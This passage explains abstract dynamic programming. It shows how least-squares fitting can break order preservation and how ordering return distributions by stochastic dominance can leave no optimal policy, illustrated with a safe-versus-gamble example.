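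Approximation fits the definition only in part. Suppose a program applies T_σ and then replaces the result with a fitted function. If the fitting step preserves order, the combination is again an ADP. Averaging over neighbouring states preserves order, but fitting a straight line by least squares may not. For example, if three states at 0, 1 and 2 all have value 0, the fitted line is zero everywhere. Raising the last value to 1 lowers the fitted value at 0 to −1/6. An increase in one state's value has lowered the value at another, as in the mean–variance problem.

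### When values are probability distributions

Distributional dynamic programming assigns to each state the whole distribution of the discounted return. Given such an assignment, the operator of policy σ gives state x the distribution of r(x, σ(x)) + βG, where G is drawn from the distribution assigned to the random next state x′. Stachurski and Sargent order these assignments by stochastic dominance. One distribution lies above another if every bounded increasing function has at least as high an average under it. Each operator preserves this order and, with bounded rewards and β below 1, has exactly one fixed point, so every policy has a lifetime value.

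The difficulty is in choosing between policies, because stochastic dominance leaves many pairs unranked. In the gamble example, playing safe gives 10 for certain, and gambling gives 19 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise. Neither dominates the other, so there is no optimal policy. Their least upper bound is a return of 19 with probability 0.6 and 10 otherwise, and no policy has this return distribution. For the same reason, there may be no greedy policy, and the optimality theorems do not apply.

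One therefore needs a criterion that ranks every pair. Expected value does this, and it leads back to the Markov decision process. Expected shortfall below a target also works if the state includes the remaining gap to the target. *Decoupling Time and Risk* combines this shortfall criterion with return distributions. It finds the best distribution for each initial gap, then chooses the best initial gap.
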